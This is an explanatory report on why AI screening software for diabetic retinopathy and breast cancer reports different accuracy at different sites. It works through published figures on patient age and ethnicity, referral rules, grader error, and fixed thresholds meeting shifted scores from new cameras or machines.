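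Younger patients can also have more false positives. Seven of the eight London products had a higher false positive rate in patients under 30 than in those aged 30 to 44. For Retmarker the rates were 35.4% and 17.3%. A likely reason, based on the Lodi study, is that healthy young retinas are shiny. The ophthalmologist there attributed 17 false positives to ordinary light reflexes, and the median age of those patients was 33. Specificity for referable disease in Lodi was 70.0% under the age of 65 and 82.2% above it, the reverse of the usual pattern. It was 50.0% in type 1 diabetes, which tends to start young, but only 77 patients had that type.

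Other eye diseases also set off the software. In Lodi, 35 of the 161 flagged patients without retinopathy had another finding in the retina or optic nerve, such as a membrane on the retina's surface or the deposits that come with macular degeneration. Several of them may have needed an eye appointment anyway. A site where many patients have other eye diseases will record a lower specificity.

### Ethnicity and the colour of the retina

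The London products differed in which ethnic groups they flagged by mistake. The table gives each product's false positive rate by group.

| Product | White | Black | South Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artelus | 54.4% | 37.8% | 38.5% |
| Retmarker | 32.5% | 23.6% | 19.4% |
| EyeCheckup | 62.4% | 56.7% | 60.3% |
| NEC | 70.5% | 69.3% | 68.9% |
| OphtAI | 25.2% | 26.7% | 25.5% |
| Remidio | 17.2% | 21.8% | 19.7% |
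| MONA | 10.0% | 16.3% | 15.1% |
| EyeArt | 35.8% | 48.1% | 39.7% |

Artelus wrongly flagged White patients much more often than Black patients, and EyeArt did the opposite. EyeArt would therefore produce fewer false positives than Artelus at a site with mostly White patients and more at a site with mostly Black patients. A health service that compared the two products' false positives at one site could choose the wrong product for another. EyeArt also found more disease in every group, which would matter to the choice as well.

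White patients in London were older, with an average age of 64 compared with 61 for Black patients and 58 for South Asian patients, so age could account for some of the difference in false positive rates. Applying Artelus's age-specific rates to each group's ages predicts a false positive rate of 48% for White patients and 45% for Black patients, so age explains about 3 of the 17 points between them. For EyeArt, age alone predicts a slightly higher rate in White patients, so adjusting for it widens the actual gap. Mild retinopathy doesn't explain Artelus's gap either, because among visits with no retinopathy, Artelus flagged 50.3% of White patients and 32.6% of Black patients.

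Artelus also flagged 51.6% of non-referable visits from the least deprived fifth of neighbourhoods, compared with 40.5% from the most deprived fifth. White patients were about three times as likely as Black patients to live in the least deprived areas, so this difference probably reflects the ethnic one.

The eight products' errors went in both directions, whereas all eight should have done worse on darker retinas if those were simply harder to read. This suggests that the cause lies in how each product responds to pigment, possibly because of the images it was trained on. The London results can't confirm this, because the researchers recorded ethnicity, not pigment.

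Ethnicity is only a rough guide to the amount of pigment in a patient's retina. Rajesh, Olvera-Barrios and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning derived retinal pigment score from ophthalmic imaging*, built a program that removes the blood vessels and optic nerve from a retinal photograph and turns the average colour of what remains into a score. They applied it to 44,320 people in UK Biobank. Average scores differed strongly between ethnic groups, but the groups overlapped widely. When the researchers divided the range of scores into fifths, every ethnic group had people in every fifth, except that no Chinese participants fell in the palest. The score was also linked to 20 regions of the genome, 17 of which earlier research had tied to hair, skin or eye colour, so it seems to measure pigment. The researchers suggest using it to describe the images that developers use to train and test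 their software. A hospital could use such a score, instead of ethnic labels, to check whether its patients' retinas resemble those in a product's trial.

Evidence from outside London is mixed. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* describes a research model whose sensitivity for referable disease ranged from 50% to 79% across ethnic groups. This model varied more than any product in London, even though its developers had trained it on an ethnically diverse set of images from several hospitals.

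By contrast, *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* reports that age, sex and ethnicity had no significant effect on the accuracy of AEYE-DS, a product sold in the United States. The percentages from its first trial are consistent with the device detecting 53 of 57 cases. Even with all 57 cases combined, the margin of error on sensitivity runs from 83% to 97%. With the smaller numbers in each ethnic group, a trial of that size could easily miss a ten-point difference.

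### Three English programmes with one protocol

Heydon's study shows how much these differences matter when sites take their pictures the same way. Its three programmes, North East London, South East London and Gloucestershire, all followed the English protocol.

| | North East London | South East London | Gloucestershire |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 35.8% | 50.8% | 66.9% |
| Asian | 43.0% | 13.2% | 2.5% |
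| Black | 15.4% | 26.3% | 1.0% |
| Ethnicity not recorded | 4.6% | 7.6% | 29.3% |
| Mean age | 60 | 61 | 66 |
| Ungradable visits | 3.0% | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| Referable disease | 5.4% | 5.2% | 3.8% |
| Specificity | 53.5% | 52.4% | 56.0% |

The software flagged all 462 pre-proliferative and proliferative cases, and at least 97% of the mild cases with maculopathy in each programme. Specificity differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points across the three programmes, even though their populations were very different.

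The ethnic mix would produce a gap of about this size. If patients of unrecorded ethnicity resemble the others in their programme, the false positive rate based on the newer version of EyeArt would be about 36% in Gloucestershire and 40% in the two London programmes. These levels differ from those Heydon and colleagues found with the older version, but the predicted gap is close to the real one. The predicted gap between programmes is about 4 points, smaller than EyeArt's 12-point difference between Black and White patients, because every programme serves a mixture of people.

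Some differences between the programmes also offset each other. Gloucestershire had the most mild retinopathy, which EyeArt nearly always flags, and this lowered its specificity. If all three programmes had had the same share of mild cases, specificity would have ranged from 50.5% in South East London to 57.8% in Gloucestershire. Heydon and colleagues list age, ethnicity, picture quality and differences between graders as possible causes of the remaining variation, but their data can't separate the effects of these factors.

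Results still vary more between sites that take pictures differently. Seattle and Atlanta were 14 points apart in their share of ungradable visits, while the English programmes were about 1 point apart. In the Indian house-to-house study, which used no drops, one algorithm's specificity for hospital referral varied by 27 points between sites. Those sites were smaller, so chance accounts for some of the spread. Even so, when one product's results differ by tens of points between two sites, the way the sites take pictures is a more likely cause than their patients.

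The English study is weaker evidence than it seems, because every programme in it used dilating drops. It shows that varied populations can give similar results under one good protocol, but it doesn't measure how a worse protocol would affect those results. Dilation may also hide differences between patients. Older people have smaller pupils, so age would probably have a much larger effect at a site that doesn't use drops than it did in these programmes.

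The result also depends on the product. EyeArt flagged about half of all visits, and its sensitivity was so close to 100% that it had little room to vary. If Artelus's differences between ethnic groups held in the same three programmes, its false positive rate would be about 44% in North East London and 54% in Gloucestershire. Gloucestershire's older patients would probably widen that gap, since Artelus flags older people more often.

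## Different referral rules and different human graders

Two sites can photograph the same patients with the same camera, run the same software and still publish different accuracy figures, because accuracy is measured against what each site treats as the right answer. Sites differ in their referral rules and in how their graders read the pictures.

### One patient, four rules

US veterans' hospitals would refer a person with good eyesight, five blot haemorrhages (small round bleeds) in the lower half of one retina, and no other damage, because they refer any retinopathy. A clinic that uses the common international threshold of moderate disease would also refer this person, because haemorrhages go beyond the microaneurysms that define mild disease.

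In England this person would return for routine screening. The NHS Diabetic Eye Screening Programme's *grading definitions for referable disease*, updated in December 2025, require at least eight blot haemorrhages before the grade rises from mild to pre-proliferative. Gavin's *Diabetic Eye Screening Grading Scheme Guidance* (2025) gives Scotland's threshold as four. Patients with four or more in only one half of the retina are photographed again in six months, and those with that many in both halves go to an eye clinic.

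The rules for the macula differ as well:

| Rule | Retinopathy that counts | Macular signs that count |
|---|---|---|
| US veterans' hospitals | Any | No separate rule, since any sign of retinopathy counts |
| Common international rule | Moderate or worse | Fatty deposits within one disc diameter (the width of the optic disc) of the fovea |
| England | Pre-proliferative or worse | Fatty deposits near the fovea or in a large group, or microaneurysms or bleeding near the fovea with eyesight of 6/12 or worse |
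| Scotland | Four or more blot haemorrhages in both halves, beaded veins, abnormal small vessels or new vessels | Swelling on an OCT scan that has distorted the centre of the macula |

The English rule takes account of eyesight, which the photographs do not record. A person with 6/12 eyesight has to stand at 6 metres to read what most people can read at 12. When Rudnicka and colleagues tested the effect of a programme also flagging everyone in London with eyesight that poor, sensitivity for the weakest of the eight products rose from 83.7% to about 87%.

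Referral rules also change over time. English graders now split pre-proliferative disease into lower and higher risk, and send lower-risk patients to a surveillance clinic for more photographs instead of to a hospital. A future study that counted only hospital referrals as disease would not be comparable with the London one.

### Rescoring the same results

The London study shows how much the rule matters, because its researchers published the number of visits at each grade and the share that each product flagged. These are the figures for EyeArt version 3, without the visits whose pictures the graders could not read:

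| Final human grade | Visits | Share flagged | Visits flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retinopathy | 131,669 | 26.4% | 34,761 |
| Mild, healthy macula | 39,668 | 84.5% | 33,519 |
| Mild, with maculopathy | 18,620 | 97.8% | 18,210 |
| Pre-proliferative | 3,881 | 99.8% | 3,873 |
| Proliferative | 1,978 | 99.4% | 1,966 |

The English rule counts the last three rows as disease. EyeArt flagged 18,210 + 3,873 + 1,966 = 24,049 of those 24,479 visits, a sensitivity of 98.2%. It also flagged 34,761 + 33,519 = 68,280 of the other 171,337 visits, so its specificity was 60.1%. The published figure is 60.2% because the shares above are rounded.

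If any retinopathy counts as disease, the mild visits in the second row count as diseased. The 33,519 that EyeArt flagged change from false alarms to correct results, and the 6,149 that it cleared become misses. With the same EyeArt output, sensitivity becomes 57,568/64,147, or 89.7%, and specificity becomes 96,908/131,669, or 73.6%.

A third rule could ignore the macula, as the Italian study in Lodi did, and count only pre-proliferative disease or worse.

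| What counts as disease | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any retinopathy | 89.7% | 73.6% | 62% |
| English rule | 98.2% | 60.2% | 26% |
| Pre-proliferative or worse, macula ignored | 99.7% | 54.5% | 6% |

The London counts can't be rescored exactly under the international rule because the English "mild" grade includes haemorrhages and fatty deposits, which are moderate on the international scale. EyeArt's figures under the international rule would probably fall between the first and last rows.

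The referral rule affects some products more than others. MONA flagged only 44.1% of mild retinopathy cases with a healthy macula, so counting any retinopathy as disease lowers its sensitivity from 84.2% to 59.4% and raises its specificity from 86.5% to 95.7%. Lee and colleagues counted any retinopathy as disease when they scored the algorithms in Seattle and Atlanta, which helps explain why sensitivities there were as low as 51%, while no product in London had a sensitivity below 83.7%.

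In an Oslo pilot study, *Comparison of Validity and Reliability of Manual Consensus Grading vs. Automated AI*, EyeArt had a sensitivity of 94.0% and a specificity of 72.6% for any retinopathy. For moderate disease or worse, unlike in London, sensitivity fell to 89.7% and specificity rose to 83.0%. The Oslo researchers used the severity grade that EyeArt gave each eye, so when they narrowed the definition of disease, they also narrowed what counted as a flag. In London, a flag always meant any sign of retinopathy or an unreadable picture. To compare two studies, a reader therefore needs to know what each counted as disease and as a flag.

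### Where the right answers come from

Most reference standards come from people grading the same photographs that the software analyzes. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covers 167 sets of images used to test eye software. One person graded 17% of the sets, two people graded 26%, and three or more graded 25%. The studies did not specify the number of graders for the rest.

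Even a specialist misses many cases when grading alone. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards for evaluating machine learning* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), three retina specialists graded 1,958 photographs separately, then discussed every disagreement until all three agreed. Measured against the agreed grades, each specialist alone had found 74% to 82% of the cases of moderate or worse disease, with a specificity of 99%. A majority vote of the three found 88%.

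Three ophthalmologists graded the same photographs, and a retina specialist examined why their majority vote differed from the agreed grades. The most common reasons were missed microaneurysms (36%), dust spots and other artefacts (20%), and confusion between a microaneurysm and a haemorrhage (16%). When an eye has no other damage, that last distinction separates mild from moderate disease, and so determines whether the patient is referred.

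Errors like these make the software's measured accuracy depend on how common the disease is, even when its true accuracy is constant. Suppose that at two sites the software detects 90% of people with the disease and clears 90% of people without it. The reference standard at both sites is one specialist, who detects the disease in 78% of people who have it and wrongly diagnoses it in 1% of people who don't.

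Suppose 100 of 1,000 people have the disease. The specialist marks 78 of those 100 as diseased, along with 9 healthy people, for a total of 87. The software flags about 70 of the 78 and 1 of the 9, so its measured sensitivity is 71/87, or 82%. The 22 cases that the specialist missed count as healthy, so the 20 or so that the software flags are recorded as false alarms.

| | 10% have the disease | 30% have the disease |
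|---|---|---|
| True sensitivity and specificity | 90% and 90% | 90% and 90% |
| Measured sensitivity | 82% | 88% |
| Measured specificity | 88% | 83% |

This assumes that the specialist and the software make unrelated mistakes. In practice, both are likely to miss the same faint lesions, which makes the software look better than it is.

Many studies use two graders and send only their disagreements to a senior colleague. In the Liberian study, Sam and colleagues had two optometrists grade the pictures, and a retina specialist reviewed only the cases where they disagreed, so nobody rechecked cases that both had cleared. The software found 10 of the 11 people graded as having referable disease, or 91%. If the optometrists and the software had all missed one other case, the true figure would have been 10 of 12, or 83%.

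The problem is worse when the software is one of the two graders. Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, tested Google's algorithm on about 25,000 photographs from Thailand's screening programme. Retina specialists reviewed the photographs on which the algorithm and the local grader disagreed about referable disease. Where the two agreed, their shared grade usually counted as correct. On that basis, sensitivity was 96.8% for the algorithm and 73.4% for the local graders. The specialists also reviewed 5% of the agreed photographs. When the researchers applied the error rate from that sample to the rest, these figures fell to 86.2% and 61.1%.

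In London, a second grader checks every visit where the first grader sees retinopathy, but only 10% of those where the first grader sees none. Rudnicka and colleagues cite an estimate that human graders miss 11% of mild cases. At that rate, about 4,900 of the 131,669 visits graded as healthy would be missed mild cases. If EyeArt flagged these as often as other mild cases, about one in eight of its false alarms in that group would be real disease. The limited second grading also makes the human graders look better, because the first grader's answer is the reference standard for most of the visits they graded as healthy.

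Photographs are a particularly weak reference standard for disease in the macula. Graders of ordinary photographs look for fatty deposits and infer swelling from them, and even the expert readers in the IDx-DR trial missed most of the central swelling that OCT scans showed. Some specialists in Krause's study also started out counting fatty deposits within two disc diameters of the fovea, although the protocol set the limit at one.

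An examination through dilated pupils, as in the German study in Greifswald, covers patients whose photographs nobody can read and parts of the retina outside the photographs. Disease that the photographs never showed then counts as a miss for the software. Its sensitivity can therefore be lower when measured against an examination than against graders of the same photographs, even if it reads the photographs equally well.

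### How often graders agree

Raw agreement between graders is misleading when most eyes are healthy. If two graders each call 10% of eyes referable at random, they will agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of them. Kappa is a measure that removes this chance agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two graders actually agree on 93% of eyes, kappa is (0.93 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.61. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

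In the Indian house-to-house study, optometrists or ophthalmologists at each site graded the handheld photographs first, and a second group graded them again at a reading centre. Nunez do Rio and colleagues report these kappas for referable retinopathy:

| Comparison | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Site graders and reading-centre graders | 0.60 |
| Site graders and final grade | 0.66 |
| Reading-centre graders and final grade | 0.84 |
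| Software and final grade | 0.47 |

The senior ophthalmologists who settled disagreements could see both earlier grades, so the final grade was partly based on the grades in the second and third rows, but not on the software's. The software's 0.47 is therefore more fairly compared with the 0.60 between the two groups of human graders, though the software also had fewer pictures to work from. The gap between 0.66 and 0.84 matters for comparing sites, because a study that relied on site graders alone would have had a different, and probably less reliable, reference at each of the 20 sites.

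Specialists do not always agree with each other more than other graders do. Grzybowski, Brona and colleagues (2022), in *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists*, report kappas between 0.52 and 0.78 for three Polish retina specialists. The three agreed on severity for only 2 of 36 patients with more than mild disease. Discussing disagreements helps a great deal. Ali, Basham and colleagues (2019), in *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy*, gave the same 499 photographs to five panels of three retina specialists, who reviewed their disagreements until they resolved them. The four remote panels had kappas between 0.92 and 0.96 against the panel that met in person. These figures use a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses on the severity scale, so they are not directly comparable with a kappa for a yes-or-no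 decision.

### One panel for every site

Researchers can check whether the software really performs differently at two sites by having one panel regrade a sample of visits from both. The panel should use one written rule and not know where a picture was taken or what grade the software and the local graders gave it. If the software's accuracy still differs between the sites, the difference comes from the pictures, the patients or chance. If the difference disappears, it came from the local rules or graders.

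The Thai study came close to this design. Each of its 13 regions had its own grader, and a single group of specialists judged the disagreements from all of them. Against that common standard, the local graders' sensitivity for moderate disease or worse ranged from 41% to 91%, and the algorithm's from 89% to 99%. The weakest grader missed 59% of the diseased images in that region, and the algorithm found at least four in five of those. If that grader's readings had been the reference standard, all of those correct detections would have counted as false alarms.

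The sample must include visits that both the software and the local graders cleared, because any cases they both missed will be among them. It also has to be large, because a few changed grades can shift the estimate substantially. The Thai specialists reviewed 1,250 photographs on which the software and the graders had agreed, and changed the grade on fewer than 50. Each of those stood for about 20 others, so the changes lowered the algorithm's estimated sensitivity by more than ten points.

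Most of the cost of regrading is specialists' time. Lee and colleagues allowed 10 minutes to open, read and report on a visit. *Surveillance of people with previously successfully treated diabetic macular oedema* gives a similar figure, an average of 10 to 12 minutes for an ophthalmologist to read a patient's retinal photographs. At 10 minutes each, three specialists regrading 400 visits from one site would need 200 hours in total, or five working weeks for one person, before they discussed any disagreements. If half of those visits had referable disease, the margin of error on a sensitivity of 90% would still be about four percentage points each way. At the same rate, three graders would have needed about 370 hours to regrade the 735 visits from Seattle and Atlanta.

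If the sites have OCT scans, reading them adds little work. Trained graders needed about 4 minutes per patient, or 28 hours for 400 patients. Without scans from the time of the visit, no panel can detect swelling that the photographs don't show. Regrading also can't detect disease that is outside the photograph or hidden by a cataract.

A panel's answers can also be consistent without matching what local doctors would do. Krause's specialists refined the definitions as they argued, and all three considered the result more precise than everyday practice. A panel also needs the same records as the local graders. If a panel regraded the London photographs without the eyesight results, it would clear some patients who would be referred under the English rule, and the software's measured accuracy would change for a reason unrelated to the photographs.

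## When a fixed threshold meets different images

Software can perform differently at two sites even when the same panel grades all the images, because the manufacturer usually sets the threshold before any clinic installs the software. A different camera, an undilated pupil or new image-processing software can then change the scores while the threshold stays the same. A site can sometimes correct the problem by adjusting the threshold, but in some cases no threshold will work.

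### Ten patients and one threshold

Suppose software scores ten people from 0 to 100 and flags anyone above 50. Five have referable disease and five do not. The table gives their scores on good pictures, on pictures from a new camera that raises or lowers every score by 15 points, and on blurred pictures that hide some of the disease.

| Pictures | Scores, no disease | Scores, disease | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
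|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16, 20, 25, 38, 46 | 42, 58, 66, 75, 82 | 4/5 | 5/5 | 0.96 |
| All scores 15 higher | 31, 35, 40, 53, 61 | 57, 73, 81, 90, 97 | 5/5 | 3/5 | 0.96 |
| All scores 15 lower | 1, 5, 10, 23, 31 | 27, 43, 51, 60, 67 | 3/5 | 5/5 | 0.96 |
| Disease blurred | 16, 20, 25, 38, 46 | 18, 30, 44, 66, 75 | 2/5 | 5/5 | 0.72 |

The AUC compares each person who has the disease with each person who does not, which makes 25 pairs. On the original pictures, the person with the disease has the higher score in 24 of them. In the other pair, the person with the disease scores 42 and the healthy person scores 46. Adding 15 to every score, an example of a score shift, changes none of these comparisons, so the AUC stays at 0.96. But the software now flags two healthy people, whose scores have risen above 50. Raising the threshold to 65 restores the original result for all ten people.

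Blurring, by contrast, lowers the scores of the people with disease so that some fall below those of healthy people, and the AUC drops to 18/25, or 0.72. To catch four of the five again, the site would have to lower the threshold below 30, and the software would then flag two healthy people as well. This is ranking loss, which only better images or better software can repair.

A score shift changes results only for people near the threshold. In the example, the 15-point rise changed the result only for the three people who had scored between 35 and 50. The same shift will therefore change more results at a site where many patients score close to the threshold than at a site where few do.

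Changing cameras doesn't shift every score by exactly the same amount, so the AUC usually changes a little. But a large shift in scores can leave the AUC almost unchanged while changing sensitivity and specificity at a fixed threshold, and a study that reports only the AUC will not reveal this.

### The same eyes with and without drops in Brazil

Dilation can shift scores even when every picture is readable. In *Impact of mydriasis on image gradability and automated diabetic retinopathy screening*, Costa, Restrepo and colleagues (2026) photographed 327 people in Brazil with a smartphone-based handheld camera, before and after dilating drops. Graders could read 82.1% of the pictures taken after dilation and 55.6% of those taken before.

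The researchers trained a neural network to detect any retinopathy, using only pictures of dilated eyes taken with the same type of camera during a screening campaign in another part of Brazil. They then ran the network on 597 pairs in which both the dilated and the undilated picture were readable.

The AUC was 0.94 with drops and 0.93 without, a difference that could easily be chance. The best thresholds differed more. Costa and colleagues found that the threshold with the highest Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) was 0.859 for dilated pictures and 0.948 for undilated ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Read as probabilities, these are odds of about 6 to 1 and 18 to 1. The network therefore seems to have given undilated pictures higher scores, so a threshold suited to dilated eyes would flag too many people without drops.

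| | Dilated | Undilated |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Best threshold | 0.859 | 0.948 |
| Sensitivity at that threshold | 86.9% | 83.4% |
| Specificity at that threshold | 88.4% | 88.0% |

Each set of pictures gave similar accuracy when it had its own threshold. Both thresholds were far above the 0.5 that the researchers had used on their original pictures. Something besides dilation must have raised the scores, since the dilated pictures came from the same type of camera as the training pictures. The patients may be part of the reason, because more than half of them had retinopathy, compared with 23% of the examinations in the training campaign, and many had advanced disease.

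The paper also reports an accuracy (the share of pictures classified correctly) of 85.2% with drops and 79.7% without, but its error counts contradict these figures. It lists 108 false positives and 53 missed cases for dilated pictures, and 120 and 19 for undilated ones. Out of 597 pictures, those errors would give an accuracy of 73.0% with drops and 76.7% without, which reverses the order. The counts also contradict the paper's statement that drops improved sensitivity, because the network missed fewer cases without drops. Higher scores on undilated pictures would produce fewer misses and more false positives, so the counts and the thresholds at least indicate a shift in the same direction.

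The near-equal AUCs apply only to eyes that were readable both with and without dilating drops. Almost half of the undilated pictures were unreadable, and the network would probably have ranked those much less accurately. Drops affected the number of usable pictures far more than how well the network ranked them.

Scores can also shift when software moves to another country. In *Necessity of Local Modification for Deep Learning Algorithms to Predict Diabetic Retinopathy*, Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained three networks on American photographs and tested them on 4,038 from Taipei City Hospital. The networks agreed with the graders better in Taipei than on American test pictures (a weighted kappa of 0.85 against 0.79 for one of them), but they tended to rate the disease as more severe than the Taipei specialists did. The researchers suggest that darker retinas and more short-sightedness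 could raise the scores. The same pattern would appear if the local specialists applied the grading scale differently, and these data aren't enough to separate the explanations.

### Moving the threshold in Greifswald

The Greifswald study is the clearest example of a clinic adjusting a retinopathy product to its own patients. RetCAD, one of the two programs tested there on undilated photographs, scores each eye from 0 to 5, and the manufacturer treats a score above 2 as moderate disease or worse. Poschkamp and colleagues tried two lower thresholds on the 1,618 patients who had a photograph. A threshold of 1.02 had the highest Youden index, but they recommended 0.1 for their own clinic to miss as little disease as possible.

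The published percentages correspond to these numbers of patients:

| RetCAD threshold | Cases found, of 267 | Sensitivity | Flagged by mistake, of 1,351 | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (manufacturer) | 188 | 70.4% | 83 | 93.9% |
| 1.02 (highest Youden index) | 232 | 86.9% | 234 | 82.7% |
| 0.1 (Greifswald) | 250 | 93.6% | 418 | 69.1% |

The AUC was 0.915 throughout, since the scores did not change. Lowering the threshold from 2 to 1.02 found 44 more people with disease and flagged 151 more without it, or 3.4 false alarms for each extra case. Lowering it further to 0.1 found another 18 cases and added 184 false alarms, or about 10 for each extra case.

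The Youden index is highest at 1.02 because it gives a percentage point of sensitivity the same value as a percentage point of specificity. Here, one point of sensitivity is 2.67 people with the disease and one point of specificity is 13.51 people without it, so a change in threshold improves the index only if it adds fewer than about five false alarms for each extra case found. The Greifswald doctors were willing to accept ten. The index's limit is higher where disease is rarer, at about seven false alarms per case for England's prevalence of 12.2%. The threshold with the best Youden index is therefore a starting point, and a clinic that knows the consequences of a missed case and an unnecessary visit can reasonably choose another.

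The reported accuracy is somewhat too high because the researchers chose the thresholds and measured the results on the same 1,618 patients. Suppose thresholds of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 would all work equally well in the long run. In any one group of patients, one of them will look better than the others by chance. A researcher who picks that one will report an accuracy that is partly due to luck, and the next group of patients won't have the same luck. With 267 cases and a single number to choose, this bias is probably no more than a few points. Fitting the threshold on half of the patients and testing it on the other half would have removed the bias.

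A larger risk is that the next clinic's scores will differ. About two-thirds of the eyes in Greifswald scored between 0 and 0.1, so the new threshold is very close to the scores of the largest group. If a new camera raised low scores by even a tenth of a point, the software could flag a large part of that group. Poschkamp and colleagues warn that their threshold may not suit other populations, and recommend setting the threshold once, on a representative sample, before a site starts using the software.

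A score shift may not fully explain the low sensitivity at the manufacturer's threshold. Among patients with readable photographs, an ophthalmologist who read only the photographs found 78.2% of the cases that the dilated examination had found, with a specificity of 99.4%. Some of the disease that RetCAD missed at the manufacturer's threshold may have been barely visible in the photographs, and catching it meant flagging many people on very weak evidence.

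### Mammography machines in Scotland and London

Breast screening shows the effect of equipment on a larger scale. Software reads a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and can mark the woman for recall, which means calling her back for more tests.

The breast screening service in Grampian, in north-east Scotland, recalled 5.0% of the women it screened between 2016 and 2019. Mia, a commercial AI product, would have recalled 47.7% of them at the threshold its manufacturer had fixed in advance. Its AUC was 0.95, so it usually scored women with cancer higher than women without it. But the threshold was too low for the images from Grampian's five machines, which were all the same make and model.

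The manufacturer then used local data to set a higher threshold, but the recall rate jumped partway through the period. Four of the machines had received a software upgrade at different times, and the rate rose at each machine when it was upgraded. Mia would have recalled between 8.3% and 13.2% of women each month before the upgrades and between 23.8% and 38.6% afterwards. Mia had not changed, and the human readers' recall rates stayed about the same.

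The manufacturer needed separate thresholds for the two versions of the machine software, 0.27 before the upgrade and 0.43 after it. This difference is stronger evidence for a score shift than any comparison between two hospitals, because the machines and the population stayed the same and only the image processing changed. On 45,444 visits not used to set these thresholds, Mia would have recalled 13.0% of women and found 277 of the 303 cancers that screening had detected. The first human reader recalled 5.4% and found 261.

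Google met a similar problem in London. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, first tested the company's mammography software on 115,973 women screened in 2015 and 2016. They then ran it at 12 London sites in 2023, without letting it affect anyone's care. The AUC was 0.98 in both tests. The threshold, which they had set from the older data, flagged too many women in the new ones:

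| Share of women recalled | First service | Second service |
|---|---|---|
| Software, original threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First human reader, same period | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| Software, adjusted threshold | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| First human reader, same period | 4.7% | 4.7% |

In the older data, the software recalled 10.9% of women photographed on a newer Hologic machine, the Selenia Dimensions, and 6.3% of those photographed on an older Hologic model. Grampian's machines were also Selenia Dimensions, so two unrelated software products both recalled too many women on the same model.

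Kelly and colleagues adjusted the threshold after about two weeks, relying mainly on the recall rate because there were too few cancers to use instead. The study found 73 among 9,266 women, and at that rate the 3,678 women screened before the change would have included about 29. The recall rate can reveal a problem quickly, but it can't show whether the software is flagging the women who have cancer, and it varied considerably from week to week.

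### Scores that depend on the make of machine

Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran another product, ProFound AI, on 22,673 mammograms from six screening sites in the Swiss canton of St. Gallen. The sites used three makes of machine. The software gives each woman a score up to 100, and the researchers looked for the threshold with the best Youden index, first for all machines together and then for each make.

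| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers | 74 | 21 | 35 |
| Median score, all women | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Median score, cancers found at screening | 75 | 74 | 28 |
| Sensitivity, common threshold of 23 | 90.5% | 90.5% | 65.7% |
| Specificity, common threshold of 23 | 76.9% | 77.6% | 95.4% |
| Best threshold for that make | 37 | 30 | 16 |
| Sensitivity, own threshold | 87.8% | 90.5% | 77.1% |
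| Specificity, own threshold | 87.6% | 83.1% | 92.0% |

Scores for images from Philips machines were much lower, even after the researchers adjusted for age, breast density and other differences between the women. With one common threshold, the software missed a third of the cancers in those images. Separate thresholds raised sensitivity for the Philips images and cut the share of all women flagged from 18.6% to 12.7%.

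Blum and colleagues conclude that performance on the Philips machines stayed poor even with a separate threshold, and that a programme might have to stop using AI on some machines. That would be ranking loss, but the evidence for it is weak. The average of sensitivity and specificity was 84.6% on Philips machines, against 87.7% on Siemens and 86.8% on GE. With only 35 cancers, the uncertainty range for the Philips figure is about 76% to 91%. Specificity was also highest on the Philips machines, so a lower threshold could have found more cancers but raised more false alarms. The better evidence for their view is that radiologists found 33 of the 35 cancers on the same images, while the software found 27.

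Each site used one make of machine at a time, so some of the difference could come from the sites rather than the machines. The researchers suspect that the training data is a cause. According to the manufacturer, most of the software's roughly six million training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines.

The direction of a shift depends on the AI product as well as the machine. Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) set thresholds for three AI systems on Swedish mammograms from one make of machine, then applied them to mammograms from another (*Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*). The table gives the change compared with a threshold set on mammograms from the second make.

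| AI system | Philips threshold on GE images: cancers found | False positive rate | GE threshold on Philips images: cancers found | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −30% | −78% | +33% | +442% |
| 2 | −13% | −39% | +11% | +63% |
| 3 | −33% | −70% | +33% | +436% |

In Sweden, Philips images scored higher than GE images with all three systems, but in Switzerland they scored lower with ProFound. A hospital therefore can't look up one correction for its machine and use it with every product. A Swedish hospital that applied its GE threshold to Philips images would have had more than five times as many false positives (an increase of 442%) with the first system, and a much smaller increase with the second.

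A threshold also depends on the women used to set it. When Schurz and colleagues set it only on women in their forties and then applied it to everyone, the false positive rate rose by 130% to 232%. A threshold can therefore be wrong for a site even if its machines are identical to those in the manufacturer's tests.

### Learning the hospital instead of the disease

Software can also fail to rank sick patients above healthy ones because it learned the wrong thing. Suppose developers train it on chest X-rays from two hospitals, with 1,000 patients from each. At one hospital 30% of the patients have pneumonia, and at the other 5% do. If the program learned only to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, and gave every patient at the first hospital a high score, its AUC would be about 0.72 on the combined patients. Within either hospital its AUC would be 0.5, no better than chance, and at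 a third hospital it would be useless.

X-rays contain easily detected signs of the hospital where they were taken, such as the letters that mark left and right, the way the image was processed, and tubes or drains that staff insert in very ill patients. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) trained a model to identify which of four large public collections an X-ray came from, and it was almost always right. Three of the collections come from American hospitals and one from Spain.

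This proves that the information is there, but not that a program trained to find pneumonia uses it. Rafferty and Rajan also trained seven types of network on each collection and tested them on the others, and accuracy fell substantially. The largest drops were in measures that combine sensitivity with PPV, which also change with prevalence, so some of the fall may come from differences in how common each disease was. Errors in the disease labels may also have contributed. Computer programs had extracted the labels from written reports, and two radiologists who checked a sample disagreed with many of them. A network tested on a different collection may be marked wrong because of errors in that collection's labels.

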